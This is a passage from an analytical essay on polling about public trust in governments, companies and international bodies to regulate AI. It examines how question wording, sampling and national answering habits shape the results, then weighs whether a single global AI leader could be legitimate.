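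If the wording of the questions had made no difference, low confidence would have had to fall by 15 points in seven months and then rise by 20 in the next eleven. Opinion may have moved unevenly, though, because the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

One of Pew's two questions used the word "trust", offered four answers besides "not sure" and listed the United States with China and the European Union. The other used "confidence", offered five answers and was paired with a question about U.S. companies. The fifth answer probably didn't lower the score, because it gave people three ways instead of two to express at least some confidence.

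The change from naming the country to naming its government is the most likely cause. Ipsos named the government in the same weeks of 2025 and found that 31% trusted it. That is close to the roughly 27% that Pew's government question would have found that March if trust again changed steadily. The four-point difference could come from Ipsos's word "responsibly", its agree-or-disagree format, its online sample of adults under 75, or chance. Pew could test whether naming the government is the cause by asking a random half of its panel about the country and the other half about the government.

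The comparison with 2018 is harder to resolve because, as with the ratings of companies, it depends on how to count "some". Positive answers were 26% in 2018 and 25% in 2026, but the 2026 figure is 5% without "some", according to Pew Research Center. The negative answers are easier to compare because both scales end with "not too much" and an answer meaning none at all. Those answers rose from about 60% to 67%, though the 2018 survey used an opt-in panel and asked about managing AI instead of regulating it.

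In 2026, many Americans who doubted the government still wanted it to set rules for AI. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll of likely voters, four months after Pew's survey, 62% wanted the federal government to set safety standards for the most advanced AI models and check that companies met them, while 24% wanted companies to do both themselves. Democrats chose the government by 67% to 23%, even though 74% of Democrats had expressed little or no confidence in it when Pew asked.

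### Names and labels

In 2018, Americans had more confidence in "tech companies" than in the average named firm. Facebook's very low score explains only part of the gap, since Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple averaged 40% on developing AI, against 44% for "tech companies", and 35% on managing it, against 42%. People asked about "tech companies" can think of one they like, or of none in particular, while a company's name reminds them of its scandals.

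Trust also varies with the general label a survey uses. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net trust of −14 for "AI companies" and −18 for "large tech", although companies such as Google and Microsoft belong to both groups. Net trust is the share of people who trust an actor to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. If one company became the single leader, people would be judging it by name, so ratings of its whole industry may overstate how much they would trust it.

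Dreksler and colleagues report that the choice of term made little difference when Zhang and Dafoe asked people which applications used "AI", "robots" or both.

Trust scores for little-known bodies depend partly on who has heard of them. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that in 19 of the 25 countries surveyed, people with more education were more likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In the United Kingdom, 67% of people with a postsecondary education trusted it, compared with 49% of those with less education. Online panels that contain too many graduates may therefore overstate trust in distant institutions.

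When pollsters describe an unfamiliar body before asking about it, people mostly rate the description. The AI Policy Institute did this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that few voters are likely to know. After reading that the office tests AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, along with arguments on both sides, 64% of respondents wanted Congress to establish it in law. Overall, 20% were unsure, compared with 29% of independents.

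### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have thought little about who should control AI, so a survey may be the first time anyone has asked them. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer for this reason. Around a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions about AI, and a third did when Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. Yam compared these respondents to undecided voters.

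The share of people who say they are unsure depends heavily on the question. In the early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about right, while 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The second question may be harder, or it may have displayed a "not sure" option that the first lacked.

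Annenberg also measured how stable people's answers were by questioning 1,241 of them again four months later. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean the earlier answers were no guide to the later ones. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centers nearby, so the spring answers accounted for about 41% and 30% of the variation in the summer answers.

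Some people will have changed their minds for good reasons. Even the question about how often people used AI, which concerns behavior, had a correlation of only 0.66. But real change probably doesn't explain all the differences in answers, and people unsure of their views may answer differently on a different day.

National percentages can stay steady while individuals change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference that chance could explain. Annenberg's four stability checks didn't include trust in any institution. Dreksler and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested the reliability of the measures in surveys of opinion on AI.

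### Questions written by sponsors

Advocacy groups and companies pay for many AI polls and help decide how the questions are worded. The AI Policy Institute examined the effect of wording in its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel, using eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five offered a choice between oversight and a lighter approach, and three asked for a view on a single proposal.

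Support for oversight ranged from 59% for government testing of advanced models for national security risks to 78% for mandatory safeguards over no regulation. The testing question included critics' warnings about government influence over companies and slower development. The safeguards question described the safeguards as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, but mentioned no drawbacks. AI Policy Institute says its forced-choice questions set each option against its strongest objection, but the safeguards question did not.

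The eight questions also described different policies, so the 19-point range isn't due to wording alone. The institute mentions using split samples, in which random groups see different versions, but its published questionnaire doesn't mark any of the eight questions as going to only part of the sample. If everyone answered all eight, people who had just supported one form of oversight may have supported the next to be consistent.

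Two of the poll's proposals make a cleaner test, because the description of each stayed almost the same while the alternative changed.

| Proposal | Support when the alternative had no AI rules (%) | Support when the alternative had safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | 63 | 21 |
| Ban new data centers in the respondent's community | 57 | 38 |

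The AI Policy Institute draws attention to the 19-point drop for data centers, but the drop for more powerful AI was 42 points. A campaigner could accurately report that 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, and an opponent that 21% did. Separately, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, but that question offered no alternative statement.

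The same AI Policy Institute poll presented both sides of the case for shared international safety standards, including the objection that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies. Support was 55% and opposition 26%. In Fathom's poll, support for international cooperation fell to 34% when the question said that the United States would have to cede control. Shared standards are a smaller concession, so the results don't conflict, but they show that a majority can still support a proposal when the question states a drawback.

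The institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, and the results were close. That supports the institute's sampling but not its choice of words, because YouGov used the same wording.

### Habits of answering in different countries

People differ in how readily they agree with a statement, choose the ends of a scale or say they don't know. If these habits vary between countries, the same percentage can reflect different opinions in different countries.

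The use of "not sure" is the easiest of these habits to measure. When Pew asked about trust in the EU to regulate AI, 37% of Japanese but only 4% of Greeks were unsure. Excluding unsure respondents raises the share who trust the EU from 43% to about 67% in Japan, but only from 38% to about 40% in Greece. It also moves Japan from joint 17th to about ninth of the 25 countries. Which ranking is fairer depends on whether the unsure Japanese respondents had no view or were politely declining to express distrust.

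The high Ipsos results in Mexico and Argentina may partly reflect a habit of agreeing, which is hard to separate from real approval. Pew's results are less open to this problem because people rated several powers, and their ratings often differed sharply. Nigerians, for example, trusted the United States and China far more than their own country, which people who agreed with everything would not have done. Comparing actors within one country also removes much of the effect of national habits, since the same people rate each actor.

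#### Fear of answering frankly

People living under authoritarian governments may express approval because they worry that officials will see their answers. In the 47-country survey, confidence in the national government was very high in China, but so was confidence in big technology companies, at more than 90%. If fear of the state were the only cause, the government should have scored well above the companies. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize leading national firms, or may be optimistic about technology generally.

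A list experiment can estimate how many people hide their views from pollsters. A random half of respondents see three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus "I trust my government to control AI". If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, about 60% of people trust their government to control AI, although the pollster never learns which ones. If 90% had expressed trust when asked directly, about 30% may have been hiding their views.

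The method needs large samples. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, and with a sample that size the method's margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points. Their survey used direct questions instead, so we can't tell how much of the trust reported in China, Saudi Arabia and similar countries is confidence and how much is caution about answering frankly.

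### Trust on AI and general trust

If people who trust their government on AI are mostly those who trust it on everything, asking about AI specifically adds little information. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) offers some of the best evidence on this. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed their residents in 2025 about trust in public institutions.

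Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes: better-tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human oversight, transparency and fair treatment. The OECD counted a score of 6 or more as confident. On average across countries, 35% of people weren't confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about at least five.

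Individuals who trusted their government more were also more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government weren't consistently more hopeful than countries with low trust. Norway was among the countries with the most confidence in their government in the 47-country survey. A few months later, more than 40% of Norwegians weren't confident about any of the outcomes, while Korea was among the most positive countries. Norwegians who trust their government may still be more hopeful than Norwegians who don't.

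In the OECD's regression analysis, people who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were, on average, confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people who didn't. The link was weaker for every other opinion of government and for trust in the national government. People's views on how governments handle technology therefore seem to reflect more than general trust.

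However, people who expected their country to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions were also confident about 0.39 more outcomes. Climate policy has little to do with AI in public services, so this link probably reflects a broad judgment of the government's competence. The OECD suggests a similar explanation.

Other results suggest that people view AI separately from the government that uses it. On average, 52% thought it likely that public agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect it from unauthorized access or misuse. The wording differs, but the 20-point gap suggests that AI makes people more wary of the same institutions. Older people trusted their national government slightly more than younger people did, yet 41% of those aged 50 or older weren't confident about any outcome, compared with 24% of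 those under 30.

People's trust in a government on AI therefore depends partly on their general trust in it and partly on their view of how it handles technology. General opinion seems to matter more in Pew's data on foreign powers, where people have less direct experience of the government concerned. The OECD's evidence is limited because people answered many of the questions on the same 0-to-10 scale, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would strengthen the links between their answers. The questions also covered public services, not advanced AI or the rules for companies that build it.

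### Which findings hold up

The high ranking of scientists and universities is the most secure result. They came at or near the top when rated by Americans in 2018, AI researchers in 2019 and people in 47 countries in 2024. "International scientific organizations" also did well in the Future of Life Institute's forced-choice question. These surveys used different labels, scales and kinds of sample, so no single flaw can explain all the results. The order of the actors just below them is less certain. In 2018, university researchers led the U.S. military by one point on developing AI, which could be chance.

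Americans also showed low trust in their own government on AI, compared with people elsewhere, in three surveys whose questions named the actor and the task differently. The United States came last or close to it in the Ipsos and Pew surveys, and in the 47-country survey at least half of Americans reported low confidence. Americans' support for some federal oversight of advanced AI was similarly consistent, leading by at least five to two on all eight of the AI Policy Institute's questions.

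Whether Americans trust the government or companies more on AI depends on the question. Companies did slightly better on Pew's ratings, and "AI companies" also scored higher than the federal government in Morning Consult's survey, but voters strongly preferred the government to set safety standards. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concluded that people across 30 countries were more likely to trust governments than businesses on AI. It compared the 54% who trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly with the 48% who trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. Those are different tasks, so the six-point gap is weak evidence about which institution people trust more.

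Exact percentages are unreliable, especially for comparing countries. In 2025, the share of Mexicans who expected or trusted their authorities to regulate AI well was 50% in Pew's survey and 67% in Ipsos's. The OECD, which asked about new technologies in general, found 55%. A ten-point difference between two countries in one of these surveys could easily disappear in another.

Trends are more reliable when a pollster repeats the same question with the same kind of sample. Pew did this when it asked about confidence in the U.S. government, so the five-point rise in low confidence it found between 2024 and 2026 is better evidence of change than any comparison between the 2018 survey and a recent one.

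## What low and divided trust means for the legitimacy of a single leader

The surveys measured opinion of governments, companies and international bodies that share power over AI with many others. Those ratings alone do not show whether a single leader would be legitimate, and they are consistent with more than one argument. A critic could say that the public would not accept any leader because too few people trust any of the candidates. Others could reply that trust is the wrong test, or that the public distrusts a leader's competitors just as much. Distrust could also be a reason to limit a leader's power but not to stop anyone from leading.

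### The argument from low trust

In 10 of the 25 countries in Pew's spring 2025 survey, including the United States, France, Japan and Brazil, the United States, China and the European Union each had the trust of less than half the public to regulate AI. Setting the terms for everyone else is a greater power than regulating how people use AI, and people may trust a leader less with greater power. In American polls, fewer people trusted companies to make decisions about AI than to develop and use it responsibly.

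On this view, much of the world would be unconvinced by any leader at the start. People could evade its rules, and elected governments could win votes by refusing its inspectors or funding a rival. The leader would then have to rely on threats and rewards, which work only while it stays ahead.

#### An acceptance test

The strength of this argument depends on how much trust is enough, and there is no agreed figure. The table applies six possible tests to Pew Research Center's country figures, using population estimates for 2023. The 25 countries have about 3.5 billion people, or 44% of the world's population.

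| Test | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where at least half trust it | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Countries where more people trust than distrust it | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| Countries where at least a third have no trust in it at all | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Share of the 3.5 billion living where at least half trust it (%) | 60 | 18 | 26 |
| Share of the 3.5 billion living where more people trust than distrust it (%) | 64 | 19 | 84 |
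| Average trust, weighted by population (%) | 52 | 33 | 47 |

If each country counts once and an actor needs the trust of half the public there, only the EU passes in a majority of countries, and only narrowly. If an actor just needs more trust than distrust, the EU passes in 18 countries. The second test is easier because people who are unsure no longer count against the actor.

Counting people instead of countries puts the United States ahead at the 50% threshold. The main reason is India, which has 41% of the surveyed population and about half of the people counted as trusting the United States in the weighted average. Without India, average trust is 44% for the United States, 49% for the EU and 36% for China.

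India also accounts for most of the EU's jump from 26% to 84%. Among Indians, 44% trusted the EU, 25% distrusted it and the rest gave no opinion. Based on these same answers, the whole country counts against the EU under one test and in its favor under the other.

China fails every version of the test, while the United States and the EU each pass some and fail others, so whether they have enough trust depends on the version used. Counting countries makes sense if acceptance depends on governments, since each one can refuse a treaty or an inspector. Counting people makes sense if the main concern is how many of those subject to the leader accept it. If the main worry is active resistance, the most useful row may be the one on people with no trust at all. The EU does best on that measure, with the highest share in any country being 22%, in Turkey.

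Several results are close. Exactly 50% of South Africans trusted the United States, so one point less would have cut the US count to seven countries. By a rough estimate, trust in the United States on AI has fallen about five points since 2025. If the drop were the same everywhere, both South Africa and Indonesia would now be below half. Nine of the countries surveyed are EU members, so the EU's count also includes the views of its own citizens. In the 15 countries that are neither EU members nor the United States, at least half of people trusted the EU in eight, the United States in seven and China in four.

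The largest uncertainty is that Pew did not survey China, whose 1.4 billion people would add 40% to the surveyed population. With China included, average trust in the United States would stay at half or more only if at least 44% of Chinese people trusted it. Average trust in China would reach half only if about 93% of Chinese people trusted their own country, and in the 47-country survey, no more than 90% of people in any country had confidence in their own government. The weights also include children, whom Pew didn't interview, so younger populations such as Nigeria's are weighted slightly too heavily.

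#### Why trust at home does not carry abroad

In 17 of the 25 countries, at least half of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, more than for any of the three powers. But a government has little reason to expect the trust it has at home to extend to the rest of the world. China was among the countries with the most confidence in their own government in the 47-country survey, but in the median Pew country only 27% trusted China to regulate AI.

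Some of the trust in a leader's government at home is party loyalty, but people abroad have no party in that government and cannot vote it out.

Kenyans also have reason to expect less from an American government than Americans do. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people, not to everyone its actions affect. An American government could therefore serve Americans well, earn their trust and still neglect Kenyans. Its success at home would be weak evidence of how it would treat Kenyans.

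People may apply a similar preference to products. According to The Next Web, the polling firm Public First found that people in both rich and emerging economies tended to think China was ahead in AI but trusted models from their own country first. Being ahead would not by itself make a leader trusted abroad.

The EU is a partial exception. At least half of people trusted it in five of the nine member countries surveyed and in eight of the 16 non-member countries, so it did nearly as well outside its borders as inside. But its reputation on AI comes mainly from writing rules, and it doesn't control the most powerful systems.

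A leader might gain trust through the endorsement of other governments. In experiments on international organizations, statements by people's own governments and by civil society groups affected opinion of an organization more than the organization's own statements did. A recommendation from the Indonesian government would probably raise Indonesians' trust in an American leader more than a campaign from Washington would, which would give Indonesia's government something to bargain with.

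#### Acceptance without trust

The main weakness of the argument from low trust is that people comply with many authorities they distrust. Most American adults doubt that their government will regulate AI effectively, but it is unlikely that most would ignore an AI law.

In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people with little trust in government supported regulating AI about as much as people with a lot, and trust in technology firms made no clear difference either. Participants preferred some rule-makers to others, but on average they rated even the less popular kinds of proposal, such as rules written by firms, above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

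These results concern ordinary regulation. A new global leader would lack the courts, elections and long habit of obedience that support a national government. Low trust is therefore weak evidence that people would resist such a leader, but stronger evidence that the leader would have little goodwill to draw on after a serious mistake.

### The argument that trust is the wrong test

If legitimacy means a right to rule, a poll can't settle it, because popularity doesn't show whether a ruler is careful and fair or dangerous. Onora O'Neill similarly argues that the aim should be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, so a rise in trust is not always an improvement.

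Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for the normative legitimacy of international institutions that doesn't depend on popularity. They first reject three simpler standards. The consent of states isn't enough, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better but still not enough, because officials make many decisions that voters don't control. Giving everyone in the world an equal say isn't feasible, because no worldwide political community exists to exercise it.

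Their own standard has three substantive parts.

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise obtain. A feasible alternative that would do significantly better, without excessive costs of changing over, counts against it.
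- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals. Their example of a failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

An institution doesn't have to meet all of these conditions fully, but its claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them, and meets them more fully. In a bad enough situation, it could fail one and still be legitimate if no acceptable alternative existed and it had the means and the will to improve.

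Under Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition, a large gap between an institution's promises and its conduct is a reason to think that its leaders are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent. Suppose a leading AI company promised to pause whenever its tests found a dangerous ability, then repeatedly changed the tests to avoid pausing. It would fail this condition even if most people admired it.

Outsiders often can't check such things. Buchanan and Keohane instead look at how an institution responds to requests for information, which is easier to observe, and presume it illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it. This rule would be practical for advanced AI, where few people could assess a safety test but anyone could see that a company had refused to let inspectors run one.

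Buchanan and Keohane also require the right kind of accountability. They want outsiders to be able to challenge its terms, including who gets to judge the institution and by what standards. The World Bank has long been accountable, but chiefly to its biggest donors, and this can make its faults worse. An AI company that answers to its shareholders and to American courts is in a similar position, because a farmer in Bangladesh whose livelihood its systems destroyed would have no way to hold it to account.

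An institution may not need to be democratic to meet such a test. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the result of a free and fair agreement. A leader that prevented a catastrophic AI accident might claim legitimacy on those grounds.

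#### Public opinion returns

Public opinion still matters under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it, and voters influence that consent. They also say that international institutions will thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate. A leader that met every moral requirement could therefore still fail if those publics didn't believe it had.

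Consent would also be hard to interpret. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy's decision to join the World Trade Organization is fully voluntary, because staying out would do it so much harm. A country that relied on the leader's AI to run its hospitals and defend its computer networks would have even less choice. Its government might sign whatever the leader proposed, so its signature would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

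Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies that states set up and whose major actions need states' consent. Applying it to a company or a national government stretches it, probably in the leader's favor, because such a leader could act without anyone's consent. The argument that trust is the wrong test does refute the claim that a poll can prove a right to rule. But it doesn't help a leader much, since none of the present candidates clearly meets the standard as a ruler of other countries.

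### Whether people reward fair procedure and good results

If people accept institutions that behave well, a leader that lacks acceptance at first could earn it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested that premise with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Between September and November 2016, respondents answered questions about the UN's work on conflict and climate change and about the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

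Before each question, one group read a sentence describing a good quality of the organization, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain in confidence over the control group. Because people were assigned to groups at random, this gain shows the effect of the sentence.

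| Kind of quality | In how the organization works | In what it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open decision-making: +0.43 | Good effects on democracy within countries: +0.53 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decision-making: +0.46 | Effective problem-solving: +0.37 |
| Fair | Equal say in decisions: +0.26 | Equal distribution of benefits: +0.38 |

All six gains were statistically reliable. They average 0.38 for procedure and 0.43 for results, so neither clearly matters more. A leader that solved problems in secret, or consulted everybody and achieved nothing, would be less accepted than it could have been.

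The gains are small, though. A country with an average confidence of 4 out of 10 would still be below 5 after the most effective sentence. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that years of good conduct would probably have a larger effect than a single sentence, and that bad news usually moves people more than good news. Both points are plausible, but if the second is right, a leader could lose acceptance faster than it gained it.

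The effects also differed by subject. On the IMF, every quality except an equal say raised confidence. On military conflict, only the two democratic qualities had a reliable effect. On climate change none did, though the smaller groups made effects harder to detect. If people thought of advanced AI as a security matter, efficiency might raise confidence in a leader less than openness would.

An equal say had the smallest average effect. However, Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organizations lose legitimacy in people's eyes when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. An international AI body would probably have to give the most powerful states such privileges to persuade them to join.

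How much power an institution has may also matter. When researchers described international organizations to people in Germany and the United States, people had less confidence in those described as having extensive authority over their member states. But in an experiment on climate policy with 1,600 people in each country, majority voting and automatic application of international decisions at home made no significant difference to the average citizen. A single leader in advanced AI would have far more power than any of these organizations, so neither result can safely be applied to it.

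In the closest experiment on AI, by Lundgren and Tallberg, the aim of the rules mattered about four times as much as who wrote them or whether they were international. People in Germany, Britain, China and the United States preferred government over technology firms to write the rules, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. On AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference.

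A leader that visibly put safety first might therefore win over some people who would have preferred another leader. Lundgren and Tallberg think people are more likely to trust and follow rules that match public preferences, but they measured only the preferences. They found that the American emphasis on market-led innovation fits those preferences worst, including among Americans. In China, the preference for safety was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

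### The argument from the alternatives

The world has to have some arrangement for advanced AI, so distrust of a single leader has to be compared with distrust of the alternatives. Without one leader, there might be several, each with its own systems and interests, and the public distrusts those actors too. In Pew's data, most Australians distrusted both the United States and China, so they would probably not be content with the two governments racing each other.

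Competition may also make each competitor behave worse. Sargent and colleagues describe how rivalry gives firms and states strong reasons to put speed and market share ahead of caution, and gives governments reasons to weaken safeguards to attract investment. If that is right, a leader with a comfortable lead could be more careful than any contender in a close race. Buchanan and Keohane's comparative benefit condition supports this kind of comparison, because it requires comparing an institution with feasible alternatives.

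The surveys can't show which arrangement people would prefer, because most of them didn't offer the choice. RAND's list, for example, had no option for several competing leaders. The closest option was "private firms", but a respondent who chose it might have wanted one company, several competing companies or simply no government involvement.

Survey answers can change a great deal depending on the alternative offered, as they did in the AI Policy Institute's questions about banning more powerful AI. If the same holds for questions about leadership, support for a single leader could be low when the alternative is an ideal arrangement and quite high when it is an arms race.

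Several distrusted actors are less dangerous than one distrusted actor with their combined power, because each can check the others and people can switch between them. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the military could turn to other suppliers and Anthropic could do without the military's business. A single leader would remove these protections, and this would do the most harm to the people who trusted that leader least.

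A fair comparison would weigh a single leader against not building the most powerful systems at all, as well as against a race. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, most Americans wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, at least until it was proved safe. However, a ban would itself need enforcement that worked in every country able to build such systems.

A pollster could test this argument by giving respondents short, neutral descriptions of a single leader, several competing leaders, a shared international project and a halt, and asking how acceptable each would be. The single leader could be unnamed for one random group, the United States for a second and China for a third, to show how much the answers depend on who leads. Until someone asks this question, surveys can't support a claim that the public rejects a single leader or that it would prefer one to a race.

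### The argument for limits

People who distrust a powerful institution often try to limit what it can do. Citizens who distrust the police tend to want body cameras and independent complaints boards, and few want to abolish the police. The same may be true of AI, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and an even larger share want AI developers to meet independent safety standards.

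On this view, the surveys measure demand for oversight, so they help show how a leader should be organized but provide little evidence on whether there should be one. A leader could earn acceptance by letting foreign inspectors in, publishing its safety tests, sharing decisions about the riskiest systems and giving people outside its borders a way to appeal. Dellmuth and colleagues' results offer some support, since openness raised confidence in the UN and the IMF.

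Limits on a single leader would be hard to enforce. Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into standards, information, and the ability to penalize an institution that falls short. Treaties can supply standards, and inspectors and published tests can supply information, but it isn't clear who could penalize a leader that sets the terms itself. A leader that other countries could stop would no longer be a single leader in the full sense. Without that check, the limits would last only as long as the leader chose to keep them.

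That choice can change quickly. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded an end to limits it had accepted only months earlier. Anthropic could refuse because it had something the Pentagon needed, and it could go to court. A small country with no AI industry would have neither advantage against a leader that changed its mind.

Limits would therefore have to be in place before the lead became large, while other actors still had something to withhold, such as chips, data, staff or market access. The public might resist such limits, as responses to Fathom's question about ceding American control suggested. Americans may want strict limits on a leader in general but object to them when the leader is the United States. The survey evidence supports limiting a leader more than it supports rejecting any leader outright, but limits depend on institutions that don't yet exist and on concessions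 that the most likely leaders have little reason to make.

### How much expert trust should count

AI researchers trust international bodies more than the public does. Some people would give the researchers' judgment extra weight because researchers understand the technology, but the difference in trust may have little to do with AI.

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers interviewed 599 leaders in government, political parties, business, the media, research and civil society in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They compared the leaders' confidence in six international organizations with that of the general public in the same countries. On a scale from 0 to 3, the leaders averaged 1.8 and the public 1.4. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6, and existed in every country except the Philippines, where the public was slightly more confident. Leaders also had more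 confidence than the public in their national governments, by 0.4 points.

The 0.6-point gap on the UN is close to the 0.68-point gap between AI researchers in 2019 and the American public in 2018, though the questions and samples differed. Researchers may have trusted the UN largely because, like other elites, they were well educated, well paid and comfortable with institutions. The interviews with leaders support this, because differences in social position, political values, attachment to country or world, and trust in domestic institutions all helped explain the 0.6-point gap. But the leaders were not a random sample, so that gap is only a rough guide.

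Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public is. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the American public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many of them also stand to gain from it.

How much expert trust should count depends on what it is supposed to show. AI experts are better placed than the public to judge some parts of trustworthiness, such as whether a company's safety tests are sound. They have no such advantage in judging whether a government will keep its promises to foreigners, which is closer to the work of historians, lawyers and diplomats. Expert trust also has no special standing as evidence of descriptive legitimacy, which is acceptance by the people subject to an authority, because AI researchers are a tiny share of those people.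 Their opinion still matters in practice, because a leader needs some of them to build its systems.

Decisions about advanced AI also involve judgments about how much risk is worth taking, and experts and other elites may bring different values to those judgments than everyone else. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference than others for safety over innovation, and a stronger preference for government over technology firms. They did not differ significantly on whether rules should be international. An oversight board drawn only from such people might accept risks that most of the public would refuse.

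Pollsters could test how much of the trust gap between experts and the public comes from differences in knowledge. They could show a random half of a public sample the evidence experts rely on, presented by experts who disagree with each other, and then ask the whole sample whom they trust. If the gap mostly closed among people who saw the evidence, that would strengthen the case for deferring to experts until the public is better informed. If it stayed, it would probably reflect different interests or values, and researchers have no better claim than anyone else to settle those differences.
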